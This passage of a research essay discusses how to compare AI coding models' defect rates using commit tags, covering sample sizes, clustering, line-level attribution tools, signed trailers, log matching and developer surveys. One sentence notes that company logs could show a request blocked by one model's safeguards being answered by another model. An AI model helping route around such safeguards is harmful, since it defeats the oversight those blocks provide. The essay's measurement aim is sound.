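Hua found a revert rate of 0.30%. Distinguishing this from a rate of 0.60% would take 7.85 × 0.00896 ÷ 0.000009, or about 7,800 merged pull requests per model. Samples of that size should include about 23 reverts for one model and 47 for the other. The table gives the numbers for some other comparisons. The vulnerability rates are assumed, as are the higher rates in the two revert rows.

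| Outcome | Rates | Number needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| Critically flawed tests, older and newer Claude models | 10.3% and 3.7% | 230 |
| SWE-Bench Pro tasks solved, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 | 80.0% and 69.2% | 250 |
| Reverts, twice as many | 0.30% and 0.60% | 7,800 |
| Commits with a static-analysis issue, a small rise | 11.5% and 11.8% | 180,000 |
| Published vulnerabilities, twice as many | 0.01% and 0.02% | 235,000 |
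| Reverts, 10% more | 0.30% and 0.33% | 548,000 |

Leith's study of Claude-written tests was about as large as the first row requires. Benchmarks can also be small, because failures are common and every model gets the same tasks.

Ranking many models takes more data than comparing two. Ten models make 45 pairs, and at the 5% level about two of those pairs would seem to differ by chance even if all ten models were equal. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 45, which raises the required sample size from 7,800 to about 17,000.

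The formula also assumes that every pull request is independent. In practice, one developer's pull requests tend to have similar outcomes, so the tenth adds less information than the first. The design effect is the factor by which this increases the required sample:

design effect = 1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ

*k* is the number of pull requests per developer. ρ, the intraclass correlation, is 0 if one developer's pull requests are no more alike than pull requests from different developers, and 1 if each developer's pull requests all have the same outcome. Hua measured a ρ of 0.42 for whether a pull request was merged. The value for reverts is unknown but probably lower, because merging depends heavily on a developer's routine.

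The next table applies the design effect to the 7,800, using averages from Hua's data as the values of *k*. In the week before an upgrade, developers who switched models opened an average of 6.5 pull requests that named the old model. In the two weeks before Fable 5's release, its future users opened an average of 88 pull requests of all kinds.

| Pull requests per developer | Weak clustering (ρ = 0.01, assumed) | Strong clustering (ρ = 0.42) |
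|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 8,200 | 25,900 |
| 88 | 14,600 | 293,000 |

With strong clustering, the number of developers matters far more than the number of pull requests. Both figures in the last column correspond to between 3,300 and 4,000 developers per model. The true requirements would be higher, because some developers open many more pull requests than others. The medians behind the two averages were only 2 and 34.

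Hua's results show how much precision can depend on a few busy developers. When Hua gave every developer equal weight, the estimated effect of access to Fable 5 on the merge rate rose from +1.4 to +3.7 percentage points, and its interval became about three times as wide (−5.5 to +12.9).

Clustering can help if the same developers use both models, because comparing the models within each developer removes the effect of that person's habits. If each developer used the two models equally often, the design effect would fall to about 1 − ρ, and strong clustering would cut the 7,800 to about 4,500. This assumes that a developer's habits affect both models' results in the same way.

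There is probably enough public data for the most popular Claude models. According to Hua, the fifth version of AIDev contains 1,567,100 Claude Code pull requests. If 1% of them name a model in the description, as in Hua's sample of merged pull requests, that leaves about 15,700, which is barely enough to compare two models even without clustering. Reading the model names from the commits instead would give many more.

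### Questions that tags could answer

The most promising use is detecting a large change between versions of one company's model. The tool and its default commit trailer stay the same, many developers use both versions, and a few hundred examples are enough to detect a threefold difference in a common flaw. Researchers would still have to check whether the tool's instructions changed at the same time.

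Tags could also help reveal a flaw that one version repeats. Suppose one version writes the same call to a nonexistent function in 40 of 100,000 tagged commits, each in a different project, and another version never does so in 100,000. When a search finds no cases, the true rate is probably below 3 divided by the number searched, here 3 in 100,000. The first version's rate is therefore likely to be at least around ten times as high, and differences in tagging are unlikely to explain that gap. Researchers could find the flaw by searching the code itself, without waiting for anyone to fix it. Counting projects instead of commits would prevent one team's copying and pasting from making the flaw look widespread.

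Tagging habits differ too much for tags to support a ranking of all companies' models. Even when two models have the same kind of tag, small samples can reverse their ranking. In Hua's data, Fable 5's merge rate was 2.9 points higher than Opus 4.8's on 10 June (−2.9 to +9.0) and 4.2 points lower on 8 July (−7.4 to −0.9).

Tags also cannot give the true percentage of a model's code that is defective, because *s*₁ and *s*₀ are unknown. They are of little use for measuring how often a newly released model causes serious vulnerabilities. Even at the assumed rate of one per 10,000 commits, a study would need hundreds of thousands of commits and enough time for people to find the flaws.

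### Recording who wrote each line

A trailer credits one model with a whole commit, while newer formats record the author of each line. Git AI, an open-source extension to git, does this by having the coding agent report its own edits. After each edit, the agent's tool runs a command that marks the new lines as AI-written. If the developer then changes the file by hand, Git AI marks the changed lines as human-written.

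When the developer commits, Git AI stores the result in a git note, which attaches text to a commit without changing the commit's message or identifier. The note below is an invented example in Git AI's format.

```
src/login.py
  session_1 10-21,24-29
  session_2 22-23
```

The note also records the tool and model for each session. Suppose session 1 used Sonnet 5 and session 2 used Opus 5. If a later bug fix changes line 23, a researcher can trace that line to this commit, look up the line in the note and attribute the bug to Opus 5. A trailer that named Sonnet 5 would have led the researcher to attribute the bug to the wrong model.

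With these records, researchers could correct both the list of defects and each model's exposure, and see which AI-written lines people had rewritten before committing. People often revise AI-written code after merging too. In a study that Horikawa and colleagues cite, 45.1% of merged Claude Code pull requests went through further changes.

Git AI copies its notes to the new commits after a squash merge or rebase, so attribution should survive operations that often delete trailers. Its coverage still has gaps, including commands that rename files or rewrite a project's history. Code that a developer pastes in from a chatbot would presumably count as human-written, because no agent reports it.

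Software faults can also make the records wrong, as Git AI's *Changelog* shows. Copilot's command-line version, the Codex desktop app and Cursor each changed how they describe edits, and Git AI silently stopped tracking some of the code they wrote until its developers updated it. Some squash merges lost notes or attached them to the wrong commits. Another change in Copilot made Git AI report the wrong model in Visual Studio Code. These faults affected particular tools at particular times, so they could create false differences between models. Researchers would need to know which version of Git AI produced each note.

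Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a proposed common format for such records. It labels each range of lines as human, AI, mixed or unknown, and can include the exact model version. It also has a field for the tool's version, which would have helped researchers distinguish the spring 2026 fault in Claude Code from a change in the model. A fingerprint of each range helps them follow code that moves to another file.

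However, the format doesn't require a record to include the model or tool. A valid record can contain only the fact that AI wrote lines 1 to 50, which would not help compare models. The format also doesn't specify where tools should store records or what should happen to them after a rebase. Cursor supplies sample code for storing records, but two tools could follow the standard and still lose attribution at different rates.

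The line ranges and model names reveal little about what a developer asked for, but they show how much of a named person's work AI wrote. The prompts are more sensitive. Git AI's notes only link to the conversations, which the tool scans for sensitive content, redacts and saves outside git. In its version for teams, only the person who created a conversation can read the raw transcript, but team leaders can see usage patterns and contributors. Some employees may avoid the system for that reason, and tagging would become selective again.

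Adoption is hard to judge. Git AI's *Track AI Code all the way to production* claims hundreds of engineering teams as users, including many at Fortune 100 companies. Much of their code is probably private, so it would not help a public study. Teams with very large repositories can also keep the notes on a separate server, where outsiders can't search them.

OpenAI hired Git AI's founders in about September 2026, according to Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026), and Git AI is now part of the company. This could bring line-level records to Codex, whose default trailer names only the tool. OpenAI also now controls software that records how its competitors' models perform, which is a good reason for someone independent to check the records.

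Agent Trace seems to be at an earlier stage. In November 2026 it was still at version 0.1.0 and open for comments. Morph's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists several backers, including Cloudflare, Vercel, Google's Jules and Cognition, which makes Devin. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026), an April assessment by a software consultancy, reported early interest from teams and rated the format "Assess". At least one independent program, *agent-trace CLI*, implements the format for Cursor and Claude Code. It keeps its records on the developer's computer and can share them through git notes, so using the format doesn't guarantee that the data is public.

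### Standard tags and signatures

A simpler improvement would be for every tool to write the same fields in each commit. *Documenting AI-generated code commits* (Spinellis, 2026) proposes separate lines for the tool, the model, the task and the AI's role. The allowed roles include code generation, code review, bug fixing and design, so a researcher could exclude commits where the model only reviewed a person's code. In the paper's example, the model line reads "gpt-5.5 medium", which appears to record the effort level as well as the version.

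Standard fields would prevent many of the errors caused by inconsistent spellings, tool names without models and unclear roles, but they would still apply to whole commits, and developers could still delete them. The Linux kernel's standard tag reached only about 10% of commits before the maintainers dropped it. Automatic entry by the tools would probably work better. Horikawa and colleagues urge toolmakers to record attribution when the commit is made, because detection software can't recover a deleted tag later.

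The privacy risk depends on which fields a project uses. Spinellis's example includes the developer's prompts and the model's replies, and publishing these permanently could expose confidential plans or passwords. A study of defect rates needs only the tool, model, effort level and role. Spinellis also suggests putting the information in git notes instead of the commit message, which would keep the message short but not make the contents private.

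Another proposal would make tags harder to fake. *Identity-Attributed Commits* (2026) is an Internet-Draft, a working document for a possible internet standard, that describes attribution trailers with cryptographic signatures. Each signature covers a fingerprint of the project's files at that commit, so it would no longer match if someone copied the trailer onto different code. A squash merge that combined the code with other changes could also break the match.

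This signature, like an ordinary commit signature, would not prove that the named model wrote the code. It would also tie the statement to an identity, which some contributors may not want. The document was still a draft in May 2026. Even if the signature were widely used, it would not reveal AI-written commits that had no tag.

### Matching commits to company logs

AI companies could find untagged code by comparing public commits with their own logs. Cursor already does something similar for teams and large companies. Its dashboard compares fingerprints of changed lines to estimate how much committed code AI wrote, according to Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu*.

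For a safety study, this would largely remove the bias from missing tags among one company's users. The company could count a model's defective and sound commits, tagged or not, and so measure *s*₁ and *s*₀ directly. Its logs could also show when Opus 4.8 answered a request that Fable 5's safeguards had blocked, even if the trailer named only Fable 5. But the match would miss lines that developers had heavily edited, and it could wrongly include common lines that a person had typed independently.

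The privacy risk is greater than with tags, because matching would identify people who had chosen not to disclose their AI use. The logs may also contain private code and conversations. A company could reduce this risk by doing the matching itself and publishing only totals for each model, leaving out groups so small that someone could be identified. Because the company would be reporting on its own product, an outside auditor should check the matching rules and a sample of the results.

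Cursor's dashboard is for its customers' use. Copilot's cloud agent links to its session logs, but viewing them requires permission. The team version of Git AI can trace an incident to the AI session that caused it, but only for the customer using it. The matching is therefore technically possible, but these products don't give outside researchers data for comparing models.

### Asking the developers

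Researchers could estimate how many tags are missing by choosing commits at random, with or without tags, and asking the developers which parts AI wrote and with which model. To estimate *c* to within 5 percentage points when the true value is a third, they would need about 340 answers about untagged commits. If one developer in five replied, they would have to send about 1,700 requests.

The people who reply may not be typical. Suppose AI wrote a third of the untagged commits, but the people who used AI are half as likely to answer as the people who didn't. Only 20% of the answers would then report AI use. The researchers would conclude that the observed gap was 80% of the true one, but it would be 67%.

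A random sample would contain few defective commits, so researchers would need a separate sample to study selective tagging. Suppose developers confirm that Model A wrote 160 commits that later proved defective and 160 that seem sound. If 128 of the defective commits and 80 of the sound ones have tags, the estimates of *s*₁ and *s*₀ are 80% and 50%. The researchers could then correct Model A's observed defect rate from 7.8% to 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.2% to 5.9%. They would have to repeat this for every model in the comparison.

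These surveys are the most direct way to check what tags leave out, but they depend on developers' honesty and memory. Asking within a few days would help developers remember. Some might hide AI use from an employer or from a project that bans it, so researchers should keep the answers confidential and publish only totals.

A coin toss can protect developers further. Each developer privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and otherwise answers truthfully whether AI wrote any of the commit. A single "yes" therefore doesn't prove that AI was used. If two-thirds of the answers are "yes", the estimated share of AI-written commits is 2 × ⅔ − 1, or a third. But the survey would need about four times as many answers, roughly 1,370 instead of 340, and it wouldn't show which model wrote the code.

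Khosravani and Mockus set a partial precedent with their hand checks, but they didn't ask the developers. Their method can identify wrong tags, but finding missing ones requires asking someone who was there when the code was written.
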